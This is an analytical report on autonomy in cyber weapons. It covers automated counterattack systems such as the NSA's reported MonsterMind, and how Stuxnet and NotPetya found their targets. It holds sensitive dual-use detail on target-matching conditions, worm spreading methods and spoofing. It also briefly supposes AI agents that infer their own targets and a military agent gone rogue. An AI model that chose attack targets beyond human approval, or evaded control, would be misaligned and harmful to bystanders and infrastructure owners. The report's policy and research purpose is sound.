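# From automated cyber response to cyber weapons that choose their own targets

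## What it means to launch an attack and to choose its target

A cyber weapon is software that people use to disrupt, damage or disable computers, or the machinery those computers control. Network defenders run software that responds to attacks automatically, because an attack can be over before a person has read the first alert. One claim is that this automated response is a first step toward cyber weapons that also decide what to attack.

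Specialists have given three answers to the question of whether automated cyber response leads to cyber weapons that choose their own targets. One is that it tends to. Kerstin Vignard of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research leaned towards this answer. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), Vignard observed that automated responses to network threats already run too fast for people to watch or control, and asked at what point such a response would become autonomous. One of Vignard's examples was MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency programme that, according to the former contractor Edward Snowden, might come to strike back automatically at the source of an attack.

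Another answer is that responding to an attack and choosing a target are different kinds of action. Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, describes commercial security automation as the first leap toward networks that find and repair their own weaknesses, but separates that goal from "hack-back", in which a system deliberately attacks whatever defenders have identified as the source of an attack. If Ko is right, more automation leads to better repairs, and someone would have to decide separately to build a system that attacks.

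Another view is that cyber weapons have chosen targets for years. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military autonomy, said in Undark's *Forget Killer Robots* (2018) that "cyber systems have been autonomous since the first computer worm copied itself." A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory told the same magazine that much of today's malicious software is "quite autonomous, although not quite intelligent", and attacks an endless number of innocent targets.

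These people disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by "autonomous" and "choose". In the plainest sense, software chooses a target when no person approved that particular computer, network or organisation before the attack, whether or not the software has anything like a mind.

### Where a person can decide

Military planners often divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list wasn't written for cyber attacks, but it fits them fairly well. Finding means searching a network for machines of interest. Fixing means establishing what a machine is and where it is, and tracking means following it as its address or settings change. In the targeting step, a person or a system chooses which machine to attack and how. Engaging is the attack itself, which might erase data, shut down a service or switch off a motor. Assessing means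 checking whether the attack worked.

A person can intervene at any of these points, but the two approvals that matter most here are approval of the target, which is part of the targeting step, and approval of the timing, which is part of the engaging step. An automated launch removes approval of the timing, because software starts the attack or counterattack when a preset condition is met. Autonomous target selection removes approval of the target. In software, the two steps may be a few milliseconds apart, or a person may have given both approvals months earlier, when the code was written. A worm repeats the whole sequence on every machine it reaches.

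It matters a good deal which steps the software performs alone. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that software which tracks a target a person has already identified raises far fewer worries than software which finds a target and then hands the tracking to a person. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), a book from NATO's cyber defence centre, likewise treats autonomy as a property of individual functions, so the same system can have a lot of it in one function and none in another.

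### Automated and autonomous

Automation usually means following fixed rules, while autonomy means choosing among options that the designer did not list. Ko's example of automation is the security "playbook", a script that pairs each trigger, such as an unknown machine probing the network or a flood of junk traffic, with a response. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar who wrote the chapter on autonomy in Liivoja and Väljataga's book, finds that engineers tend to call a system autonomous when people set its goal but cannot foresee the exact steps it will take to reach it.

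Writers disagree about whether there is a real border between the two. Vignard expected machine learning to mark it. McFarland doubts that it exists, since a thermostat also senses its surroundings and acts on them without help, as did the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s. Lundgren and Wood agree with McFarland. They propose a sliding scale from purely mechanical devices to full moral agents, and they insist that machines anywhere on it only ever "execute processes".

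McFarland imagines a cyber weapon that carries a stored description of a type of database that holds an adversary's secrets. The weapon scans a network, compares each machine it finds with the description, and damages the ones that match. McFarland argues that the developers selected the targets when they wrote the description, even though an onlooker would think the weapon was selecting them.

That argument is right that people remain responsible, but it is less convincing about choice. The developers chose a test, and they may not have known how many machines would pass it or whose they would be. The argument also assumes that software consists of instructions programmers wrote in advance. That describes a worm well but an AI agent (a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out many steps toward a goal) rather badly, because much of an agent's behaviour comes from training rather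 than from instructions a programmer wrote.

### What "select" covers

Most official definitions of an autonomous weapon are based on what it does to targets, not on how intelligent it is. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), is the standard example. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. The 2012 original used the term "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the newer text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so little has changed. The directive's wording is still the natural place to start, although it excludes cyber systems and, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a presidential memorandum has ordered an updated version.

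Lundgren and Wood call this the "standard" view, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share. They object that it covers too much, such as landmines, missile interceptors, and even a chatbot that picks out people on social media and posts messages at them. They contrast it with a "demanding" view. Their main example is the definition by the scholars Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal and whose purpose is to exert physical force on a physical object. An earlier British definition was stricter still. It required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which made it easy for the United Kingdom to declare that it had no such weapons.

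Whether a cyber weapon counts as an autonomous weapon depends almost entirely on which of these views one accepts. Under the standard view, Scharre's worm plausibly qualifies, if it counts as a weapon at all. Under Taddeo and Blanchard's, a program that wipes every computer in a ministry does not qualify, however it found them, because it exerts no physical force. Lundgren and Wood think that exclusion is a mistake. They suggest a broad base definition that covers any machine-based weapon that, if it works properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. People then add what matters for their purpose: which functions are autonomous, to what degree, against what sort of target, and whether the weapon works in the cyber domain.

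Even the base definition leaves open what "select" means, and software makes the term more ambiguous. A person could select one machine, an organisation, or a category such as every computer running a certain program. The Pentagon's glossary is more specific. It defines target selection as the identification of an individual target or a "specific group of targets". A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. By that definition, and contrary to McFarland, no person selected the target of McFarland's database weapon, because the developers picked only a type of target.

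Organisations are harder to define as targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm launched against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance had spotted twenty minutes earlier. The formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear under the directive whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. A company's network is scattered from the start. It includes contractors' laptops and rented servers that may hold other customers' data, so a program ordered to attack "the company" still has to determine what belongs to it.

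### Four kinds of target

The four labels below, coined for this report, sort cases by how much a person decided beforehand. Suppose a foreign group keeps breaking into the computers that run a country's largest port, and the country's military has a program that can disable a computer remotely.

With a *named target*, a person has specified the machine or network in advance. For example, analysts have found the server from which the group directs its break-ins, and an officer enters its address. The program disables that server and acts on no other machine. The officer may still be wrong about who owns the server or what else runs on it, but that would be a human mistake that someone else could have caught.

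With a *traced target*, the software attacks whatever the incoming attack appears to come from, without anyone entering an address. When a break-in begins, the program follows the traffic back to a machine and disables it. If the attackers have routed their traffic through a hospital's computer, the program disables the hospital's computer. This raises two old problems of cyber conflict: attribution, which means establishing which machine, person or state is behind an operation, and spoofing, which means making an attack appear to come from somewhere else. An attacker who uses spoofing in effect chooses the victim of the counterattack. The Pentagon's 2012 directive listed spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure that could lead a weapon to hit an unintended target.

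With a *described target*, a person supplies a description, and the software finds and attacks whatever matches it. The officer describes the group's break-in tool, and the program searches for machines that have it installed. The program disables the group's servers, including some that the analysts had never found, and also a university computer on which researchers keep a copy of the tool to study. McFarland's database weapon is another example of this type.

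With an *inferred target*, a person specifies only the outcome, and the software works out what to attack to achieve it. The officer tells an AI agent to stop the attacks on the port, and the agent chooses a target and attacks it. It may choose the group's server, but it may also choose the firm that rents the server out or the internet provider for the whole district, since disabling either one would also stop the attacks.

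Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, warn of fully autonomous agents that plan and execute cyber operations, and they regard the development of these agents as inevitable. Such an agent could infer its targets, but it could also plan every step of an operation against a network that a person had named. An agent can therefore be very capable of planning without choosing its target.

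### Launching apart from choosing

Who launches and who picks the target are separate matters, and the port example can fill every combination.

| | A person chose the target | Software chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| **A person launches** | An officer enters the server's address and starts the attack | An officer releases a program that hunts for machines matching a description |
| **Software launches** | The program waits, and disables the server named last month as soon as the next break-in begins | The program answers the next break-in by disabling the machine it seems to come from |

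Ordinary weapons show the same split between launching an attack and choosing its target. CNAS (2016), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes future autonomous weapons that a human launches and that then select their own targets over a wide area. In the 1980s, the US Navy briefly fielded something close to this, an anti-ship missile that could search for ships on its own. The Pentagon's directive classifies the opposite arrangement as semi-autonomous. Software may decide the "timing of when to fire", as long as an operator decides which targets to engage.

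Software can take over the launch of an attack without taking over the choice of target. Whether it does both depends on the type of response. Unlike a counterattack on a traced target, much automated response attacks nobody and only blocks traffic or isolates an infected machine on the defender's own network. According to a Just Security essay on what unmanned vehicles should do when they lose contact with their operators, a vehicle that may strike only fixed targets that a person picked beforehand is semi-autonomous. One that may also fire in response to hostile actions is an autonomous weapon, because the machine selects what to hit. By that reasoning, a program that strikes back at the apparent source of an attack chooses targets from the day someone switches it on, though only in a narrow sense.

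Liivoja and Väljataga expect the hardest legal problems to come from defensive systems that operate inside an adversary's networks, rather than from offensive weapons. A military usually builds an offensive cyber weapon for one operation, so its lawyers can study the intended target in some detail, whereas a defensive system has to respond to whoever attacks.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a *human in the loop* needs a person to approve each action before it happens. A system with a *human on the loop* acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Just Security's article on the Pentagon's definitions matches the first roughly to the directive's semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its "operator-supervised" ones.

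People apply the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" to whole weapons, but they make more sense for single decisions. CNAS (2015) recommends asking, for each task, whether a person does it, a machine does it under supervision, or a machine does it and nobody can intervene. An officer who approves the release of a worm is in the loop for the launch but out of the loop for every machine the worm then attacks. The phrases can also describe either what a machine is able to do or what it is allowed to do. Anduril, an American arms maker, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop because the drone can fly a whole mission by itself. But the operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites.

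How much control a person on the loop has depends on how much time there is to intervene. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* explains the idea, as Scharre and Michael Horowitz use it, with weapons that must fire faster than a person can react. The person cannot prevent the first shot but can stop the next. McFarland estimates that cyber responses may have to come within milliseconds, and Liivoja and Väljataga add that a person who second-guessed the system at every step would defeat the purpose of having it. If the software copies itself, a supervisor who wants to stop it also needs some way of reaching all the copies.

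For any real system, we need to find out who set the trigger, who chose the target, whether they specified a single machine or only an organisation or a type of target, and who could still have stopped the attack with the time and means they had. With the program that strikes back at whoever breaks into the port, an officer set the trigger and the tracing software chose the target, perhaps with help from an attacker who wanted the hospital hit. The software chose a single machine, but no person knew which one until afterwards. Nobody could have stopped the attack unless someone had built in a delay.

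## The NSA's reported automatic counterattack system

MonsterMind, the programme Vignard gave as an example, is the closest known match to the imagined program that strikes back at whoever breaks into the port. Almost everything the public knows about it comes from one interview with Edward Snowden, who leaked a large collection of the National Security Agency's (NSA's) secret documents in 2013. The journalist James Bamford interviewed him in Moscow for the magazine Wired, which published the article in August 2014.

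The security expert Schneier (2014) quoted the core of Bamford's description in *New Snowden Interview in Wired*. MonsterMind would constantly scan internet traffic for patterns that indicate a known or suspected foreign attack, and automatically block any attack it found from entering the country. Other programs had done this for decades. MonsterMind was new in that it "would automatically fire back, with no human involvement."

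Snowden objected that a counterattack could hit an innocent party and perhaps start a war. He also objected that, to pick out the hostile traffic, the NSA would have to intercept practically everything that people abroad send to people in the United States.

The evidence for this is thin. Snowden had left the agency more than a year earlier and, as Engadget's *Snowden* (2014) pointed out, knew little beyond the outline. The programme was still "in the works", according to the wire report in The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, and the NSA declined to discuss it. Kim Zetter, who wrote a separate article for Wired, was more cautious than most of the headlines. SC Media's *NSA works to automatically detect attacks, return strikes from foreign adversaries* quotes Zetter as writing that MonsterMind "could one day be designed to return fire", which leaves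 open whether anyone had built the counterattack function. One news agency story, SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show*, credits "a leaked document" but neither names nor quotes it, and no such document seems to have come out since. It makes sense to treat MonsterMind as a design that one well-placed person described, not as a weapon that the United States definitely has.

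### The countermeasures in the NSA's documents

The evidence for automatic blocking is much better. In January 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published secret slides, NSA's *TUTELAGE* (2015), about a system that protects the US military's networks where they connect to the internet.

TUTELAGE acts on traffic as it passes. It can block a connection, or slow it down without the attacker noticing, which allows time for other measures. It can redirect traffic from an infected computer to a safe server instead of the attacker's. It can also change the traffic's contents. One slide shows an order to attack being changed to an order to sleep. It can make an operation look successful to the attacker when nothing has reached the intended victim. On 11 February 2011 the NSA had 794 such measures running, counting simple alerts, against 28 categories of threat.

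People prepared many of these measures in advance. In 2009, defenders used intelligence they had collected on a group the NSA called BYZANTINE HADES to build a countermeasure for one particular attack. In October 2010, the attackers emailed a malicious PDF to four people, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the countermeasure stopped the attack. In another case, analysts found internet domains that a group's malicious software reported back to. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had to approve blocking them. Approval and blocking together took less than three hours on 23 December, and less than 20 minutes for a new domain a week later.

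The most automatic example in the slides is a defence against a tool that Anonymous, a loose collective of hackers, used to flood websites with junk traffic. The tool put the phrase "Sweet_dreams_from_AnonOPs" in the data it sent. Analysts wrote a rule that looked for the phrase. TUTELAGE then chose which addresses to block, cutting each one off from every Pentagon machine once it had sent the phrase enough times.

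As far as the slides show, none of these measures damaged anything outside the military's own networks. However, according to one slide, under the heading of future capabilities, TUTELAGE "can tip QUANTUM to enable offensive action in adversary space." QUANTUM was the NSA's name for a family of techniques that insert data into other people's internet connections, for example to send a target to a server that infects it. This is the capability in the slides closest to MonsterMind, a name that does not appear in them. It is also unclear from the slides whether a person would have approved each attack.

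### From detection to counterattack

MonsterMind, as Snowden described it, would begin with detection. Sensors compare passing traffic with stored patterns and flag connections that look hostile. The software may flag a harmless connection, but at this point it has not chosen anything to attack.

The next function, blocking, needs no outside target because it happens at the defender's own border. *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?* (2014), a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog by scholars of international relations, calls this function "morally and legally unproblematic". The defender also doesn't need to know who is attacking. The TUTELAGE slides list 13 measures against "Non Attributed Malware", malicious software that the NSA had not linked to anybody. An attacker can still abuse an automatic block by sending hostile traffic that carries an innocent party's address. This does little harm,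 because the innocent party only loses contact with the Pentagon's machines until an administrator notices and lifts the block.

An automatic counterattack system chooses its target by tracing the attack. Every packet of data carries a source address, but the sender's software writes that address and can write a false one. False addresses work best for traffic that needs no reply, such as a flood of junk packets. An attacker who needs replies usually breaks into somebody else's computer and attacks from there. A trace to that computer is correct, but the machine belongs to a victim. Tracing the attack further back requires records from that machine or from the networks behind it, and these are often in another country. A rule such as "attack the source" doesn't settle how far back to go. The programmer has to decide whether the source means the last machine in the chain or the earliest one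 the software can find, and so makes a decision about targets without knowing whose machines they will be.

In an example from Snowden, quoted in The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR*, someone in China makes an attack look as if it comes from Russia, the software fires back, and the United States ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". An NSA programmer would have written the rule and the software would have applied it correctly, but the person in China would have picked the hospital.

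The programmer also has to choose the strength of the counterattack before anyone has seen the attack. One of the main objections in Duck of Minerva's post is that a response of one fixed size cannot suit every attack. Even when people choose a target with care, the result can surprise them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the outcomes of cyberattacks as often highly uncertain, because tiny details of how a machine is set up can change them. Snowden gave Bamford an example he had heard from an intelligence officer. In the officer's account, NSA hackers tried in 2012 to plant spying software on a central router at a Syrian internet provider, but wrecked the router by mistake and cut most of the country off from the internet. They could not repair it remotely.

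### From an address to an attacker

An IP address identifies a machine at best. Attributing an attack also requires identifying the person who controlled the machine and, if a government means to respond, the state behind that person.

The NSA's own cases show how much work it takes to investigate hackers. In an internal article, the NSA (2015) described how analysts studying malicious files aimed at military users in July 2009 found the address of a server from which hackers based in Asia controlled their break-ins. The agency's spying side then used the address as a lead to gather more intelligence. In another operation, the NSA broke into the networks of a Chinese group that it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. Schneier's *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense* quotes the scholar Ben Buchanan, who says the agency found, among other things, the source code of the group's tools and biographies of White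 House officials who were future targets. None of that was in the traffic the group sent to its victims, so a program that monitored only the traffic could not have used it.

Attribution is possible, at least for an agency with the NSA's reach. IBTimes UK's *The cyberwar begins* reports that Snowden, who had warned about spoofing in 2014, later insisted that the NSA would have no trouble tracing the people who hacked the Democratic Party. The two positions are compatible because investigators of a famous break-in can search stored records for weeks, while an automatic counterattack has to rely on the information its software can get within moments. Tracing everything in advance would remove this limit, but a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2010 that this was "impractical and quite likely unconstitutional."

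As of 2026, software can help attribute an attack by looking up who runs an address, comparing malicious code with earlier samples and searching logs for other machines that behaved in the same way. AI models can read code and logs much faster than any analyst, but there is little public evidence of a government letting software make the final judgement. The main obstacle is weak or missing evidence rather than speed. Analysts use coding habits, language settings and working hours as clues, but an attacker can copy these from someone else, perhaps with an AI model's help. The evidence that is hardest to fake tends to be on computers that the defender must first break into. Better software will probably make attribution quicker and cheaper where good evidence exists, but it cannot supply evidence that nobody has collected. A program that must counterattack at once may have little more than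 an address and a resemblance to earlier code.

### How often a counterattack would hit the attacker

In a hypothetical example, a system examines 1,000,000 events, such as connections and messages, of which 100 are hostile. It catches 99% of the hostile events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it responds to 99 real attacks and about 1,000 harmless events. Only about 9% of its responses are to real attacks, even though it classifies 99.9% of all events correctly. Harmless events outnumber hostile ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a 0.1% false alarm rate produces more alarms than there are attacks.

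If the software responds by blocking, about 1,000 harmless connections fail and the users try again, but if it counterattacks, it hits about 1,000 machines whose owners did nothing. If one trace in five leads to a machine the attacker owns, about 20 of the 99 counterattacks that answer a real attack hit such a machine, which is under 2% of all counterattacks. The other 79 hit other people's machines. Some of those will be hijacked computers taking part in the attack, so disabling them would at least interrupt it, but their owners would lose the use of them.

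In general, let *h* be the share of events that are hostile, *c* the share of those that the system catches, *f* the false alarm rate and *t* the share of traces that end at the attacker's own machine. The share of counterattacks that hit the attacker is *hct* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

| Invented case | Responses | Answer a real attack | Hit the attacker's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers above | 1,099 | 9% | 1.8% |
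| Ten times fewer false alarms | 199 | 50% | 10% |
| Every trace correct | 1,099 | 9% | 9% |
| Both improvements | 199 | 50% | 50% |

Better detection alone cannot raise the last figure above 20%, because four in five traces still lead to the wrong machine. A careful designer would also require stronger evidence for a counterattack than for a block. Suppose this stricter test catches only half of the attacks but cuts false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless events. The software then launches about 60 counterattacks. Of these, 50 respond to real attacks, but only ten hit the attacker.

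The real numbers could be better or worse than these. But the success of tracing, unlike the false alarm rate, depends on the opponent. An attacker who knows that the system counterattacks has good reason to route attacks through a machine that the defender would not want to hit.

### Is automatic response a first step?

The strongest reason to think so is that blocking and counterattack can use the same equipment. To block attacks automatically, a government has to build sensors that recognise them and software that picks a response. Firing back is then largely a matter of where to send the response. Slides from the NSA (2013) describe such a chain. Sensors detect a target's traffic and alert a control system called TURBINE, TURBINE constructs a response, and a node run by the agency's hackers injects it into the connection. The slides present this chain as useful for spying, defence and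 attack, and they name TUTELAGE alongside the agency's spying sensors. According to The Intercept (2014), the NSA designed TURBINE to let its network of implants, the hidden programs on computers it had hacked, grow into the millions. Another set of slides, from the NSA (2015), describes using TUTELAGE "to enable active exploitation" and calls this integrated cyber operations.

The same authority can also be responsible for both functions. Cyber Command, which approved the blocks on those domains, also conducts attacks. Commanders who have agreed to let software respond to certain events without asking them have already accepted the idea of standing approval. A counterattack would need a new permission, but the procedure for granting it would be familiar.

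There is also pressure for speed. The NSA's slides present the 20-minute approval as a success, and the obvious way to go faster is to approve actions in advance. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, describes the same pressure in warfare generally, with faster AI moving people from in the loop to on the loop.

All of this points towards automated launch. The purpose of a counterattack gives a reason to go further, to software that looks for its own targets. Zetter explained that an attacker can alter malicious code so that the sensors miss it next time, which would make a counterstrike better than a block at preventing future attacks. But an attacker who can alter code can also switch machines, so disabling the one that sent the last attack achieves little. Commanders who want the attacks to stop will want the software to disable the server behind that machine, and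 then the group's other servers. By that point the software is working from a description of the enemy instead of following a trace. AI agents could add to the pressure for such software. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* urges states to develop ways of degrading a military agent that has gone rogue, and such a defence would presumably have to find the agent first.

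A return-fire rule, however, responds only to incoming attacks and never searches for an enemy. However long it runs, it cannot pick out a power station that has never sent it any traffic. To make it search for targets, engineers would need authorisation, and they would have to give it a description of enemy machines and a way into computers that have not contacted it. By Bamford's account, blocking programs ran for decades before anyone reported plans to make one counterattack.

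The pressure for speed is also weaker than it looks. Once the software has blocked an attack, the emergency is mostly over, and according to Duck of Minerva's post there is then "no good reason to counter-strike without human oversight". Zetter's point about altered code may be a reason to counterattack, but not to do so within milliseconds. One exception is a flood of junk traffic big enough to fill the defender's connection before any filter at the border can help. Stopping it quickly may mean acting on machines elsewhere, though an internet provider can often stop it by blocking the traffic further upstream.

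The NSA's documents support the first-step argument less than they seem to. They show an agency that already had offensive tools and planned to connect its defensive sensors to them. That makes an automatic counterattack easier to build, but it is poor evidence that defensive software tends to become offensive.

The argument therefore depends mostly on whether commanders would expect counterattacks to achieve enough to keep widening them. Sean Sullivan, a consultant at the security company F-Secure, doubted that counterattacks would achieve much. He warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA's 'MonsterMind' Defense System Could Launch Cyber Counterattacks Against Hackers* that the system might hit hijacked computers belonging to Americans or their allies, and noted that a country with as few connected computers as North Korea has almost nothing to lose. He thought that finding and fixing software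 flaws would achieve more for far less money.

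## Stuxnet and NotPetya: software that found its targets without AI

A system that only responds to attacks has no target until one happens, but a worm can find targets without being attacked. In 1988 the Morris Worm disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours, and no person had picked any of them. *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) explains that the worm's author left out any channel for sending it commands because such a channel would have slowed the worm and made the author easier to trace. The worm did far more damage than its author seems to have intended.

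An essay in Undark argues that cyber weapons began choosing their own targets long ago, and that they can identify and attack targets without advanced AI. Its main evidence is worms, and Stuxnet and NotPetya are two of the best-documented cases. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers but is known to have sabotaged machinery at only one site. NotPetya damaged nearly every computer it could get into.

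### How Stuxnet recognised the plant

Stuxnet's makers, whom most analysts take to be the United States and Israel, built it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's gas centrifuges, tall tubes that spin at very high speed, were arranged in groups of 164 called cascades. The industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges probably had no internet connection, so nobody could send the software to an address or steer it once it was inside. It had to carry its own instructions and a way of recognising the right equipment. For this reason, according to McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues in *Stuxnet 0.5*, it was "designed to be autonomous".

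Analysts have recovered an early version and several similar later ones, which looked for different equipment.

| | Early version (in circulation by 2007) | Later versions (2009–2010) |
|---|---|---|
| How it spread | Inside project files for Siemens industrial software | Also across local networks and on USB sticks |
| What had to match | Labels on valves and sensors that fitted the plant's numbering, with up to 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages | At least 33 motor-speed controllers from two makers, one Iranian and one Finnish |
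| What it waited for | Steady operation, which could take about 30 days to confirm | About 13 days of motors turning at 807 to 1,210 revolutions per second |
| What it then did | Closed valves so that gas pressure rose | Sped the centrifuges up for 15 minutes and, about a month later, told them to slow almost to a stop |

The details of the later versions come from a dossier that Symantec, an American security company, published in February 2011. Speed controllers of this kind also run water systems and gas pipelines, so their number and make alone would not have been enough to identify a nuclear plant, but the speed narrowed the possibilities. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that an official who followed Iran's programme had given the centrifuge's design speed as 1,064 revolutions per second. The same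 number appears in Stuxnet's code.

Software can act on a target description that people find hard to interpret. After months of analysis, Symantec's dossier still introduced Stuxnet's target as an industrial system likely in Iran, "such as a gas pipeline or power plant." The early version of Stuxnet pointed much more clearly to Natanz. It accepted only equipment in modules labelled A21 to A28, and public accounts of the site mention modules A24, A26 and A28.

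### Who chose the centrifuges

People chose the target of the early version of Stuxnet almost entirely themselves. They picked a plant, studied it, and wrote a description that probably fitted no other site in the world. This is close to naming the target, but they had to identify it by its features because it had no address the software could use. McFarland's argument that developers select the targets when they write the description is much more convincing here than for the database weapon he imagines.

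Stuxnet did choose which cascades to attack inside the plant. It rated each one by how its equipment was configured, then attacked the six highest-rated of up to 18 cascades. No person approved those six, but they were part of a target that people had already approved, and the software's makers had written the rating rules.

Later versions copied themselves much more freely, so their targets were less settled in advance. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) points out that Stuxnet could have reached secret nuclear sites that the attackers didn't know about. If one of those sites had used the same equipment at the same speeds, Stuxnet would have attacked it, and the attackers might have learned of the site only afterwards. There is no evidence that this happened. But the attackers could not tell from the code alone how many targets they had chosen, because that depended on how many sites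 matched the description they had written.

### Where it went and what it broke

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran. The count left out any machine that could not contact the attackers' servers, so the real total was probably higher. Each copy of the worm kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers had introduced the worm at these organisations between June 2009 and May 2010.

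Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz onto the internet. Stuxnet never tried random internet addresses and spread only between computers that shared a network or exchanged files on USB sticks. In his account, contractors who worked at Natanz carried it to their other clients, perhaps a cement plant, and it then spread abroad through remote connections between companies. Its makers also set some limits on copying. For example, a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers.

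The check on equipment worked much better than the limits on copying, but Symantec found a gap in the check. Later versions contained an unfinished remnant of the valve attack. If a controller of a certain model happened to hold a data block with a particular number, this remnant could change three values in the block and perhaps disturb whatever the controller was running.

Stuxnet's effect at Natanz is less certain. Albright and colleagues worked from the reports of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors who visited the plant. In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, and in one part of the plant 11 of 18 cascades went out of service within about three months. These centrifuges usually failed at a rate of up to 10% a year, so a plant with 8,692 of them would lose as many as 870 annually. Losing 1,000 in a few months is a lot, but possible without sabotage.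 Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic agency said that engineers had caught the virus before it did any harm. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either make of speed controller, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same period. They concluded that Stuxnet might have broken the centrifuges. Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers meant to wear the machines out slowly, so that the damage would look like poor engineering, and estimates that they set Iran back by two years.

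According to Langner, nobody could have called off the attack once Stuxnet was inside a controller, because the code there had no off switch. In August 2010 Iran also blocked the servers the attackers had used to track and update the worm. The attackers' only remaining control was the stop dates they had written into the code. The early version stopped spreading on 4 July 2009, and the later ones on 24 June 2012.

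### NotPetya's route out of Ukraine

NotPetya began to spread on 27 June 2017. ESET (2017), a Slovak security company, found signs that the attackers had gained access to the update server for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine use. Customers' computers installed the malicious update automatically. NotPetya then copied itself to other machines on the same network, using a flaw in Windows and passwords it collected. It encrypted each computer's data and displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had no working key to send.

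Unlike WannaCry, a worm that had struck hospitals and companies a month earlier, NotPetya used the Windows flaw only against addresses on the local network. *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), suggests that the malware's makers probably wanted to keep the attack more targeted. But a company's internal network can cross borders, and ESET found that the victims abroad had private connections to branches or business partners in Ukraine.

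*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) estimates that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. These figures are rough. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a total of $1.2 billion, but this covers only companies that had already reported losses. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected hackers launch NotPetya malware attack* gives $1.2 billion as the worldwide cost and counts more than 150 countries. The higher damage estimate seems more plausible, since many victims never published their losses.

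The drug company Merck reported losing $300 million in one quarter and had to borrow vaccines from a US emergency stockpile. The shipping company Maersk also lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Axios adds, citing ESET, that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, where the radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl went offline.

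### What the attackers meant to hit

The attackers' orders have never become public, so their intended targets can only be inferred. The CIA concluded that hackers connected to Russian military intelligence had aimed at Ukraine's financial sector. The attack came the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day. ESET thought that the target was Ukrainian businesses more generally and that the attackers had underestimated how far the software would spread. A year later, ESET (2018) still considered the large companies hit elsewhere "most probably" unintended victims. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2018), the White House called NotPetya part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, but also "reckless and indiscriminate". Russia denied any part in the attack (Volz, 2018).

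The attackers could have been more selective. In a second analysis, ESET (2017) described a hidden function that the attackers had added to M.E.Doc weeks before the attack. It could run commands on the infected machine, and it collected the official number that identifies each organisation doing business in Ukraine, so the attackers could tell whose computer they had entered. ESET had not examined the update server, so it is unclear whether the attackers used these numbers to decide who received NotPetya. Once released, NotPetya spread by a much cruder rule and damaged whatever it reached.

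If NotPetya had checked every machine for one of these numbers before attacking it, it would probably have spared most of Maersk's computers. It would also have spared most computers in Ukrainian companies, because only the machines with accounting records are likely to store the number. Attackers who wanted to paralyse whole companies had a reason to leave out such a check.

### What a good description requires

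NotPetya's designers could have let it spread widely but damage only a few machines, as Stuxnet's designers did, because a designer can set separate tests for spreading and for doing damage. Buchanan and colleagues describe how attackers often check a machine's name, files or place in the network to confirm that it is the right one before they act.

Software with a strict test for what to damage can still cause harm if its test for where to spread is loose. Stuxnet altered tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with uranium, and their owners had to clean them. It is also hard to predict how far self-copying software will spread. Agent.BTZ, which got into US military networks in 2008, was still turning up around the world years later. Conficker, another worm from that year, infected so many machines that they overwhelmed the website they were supposed to contact.

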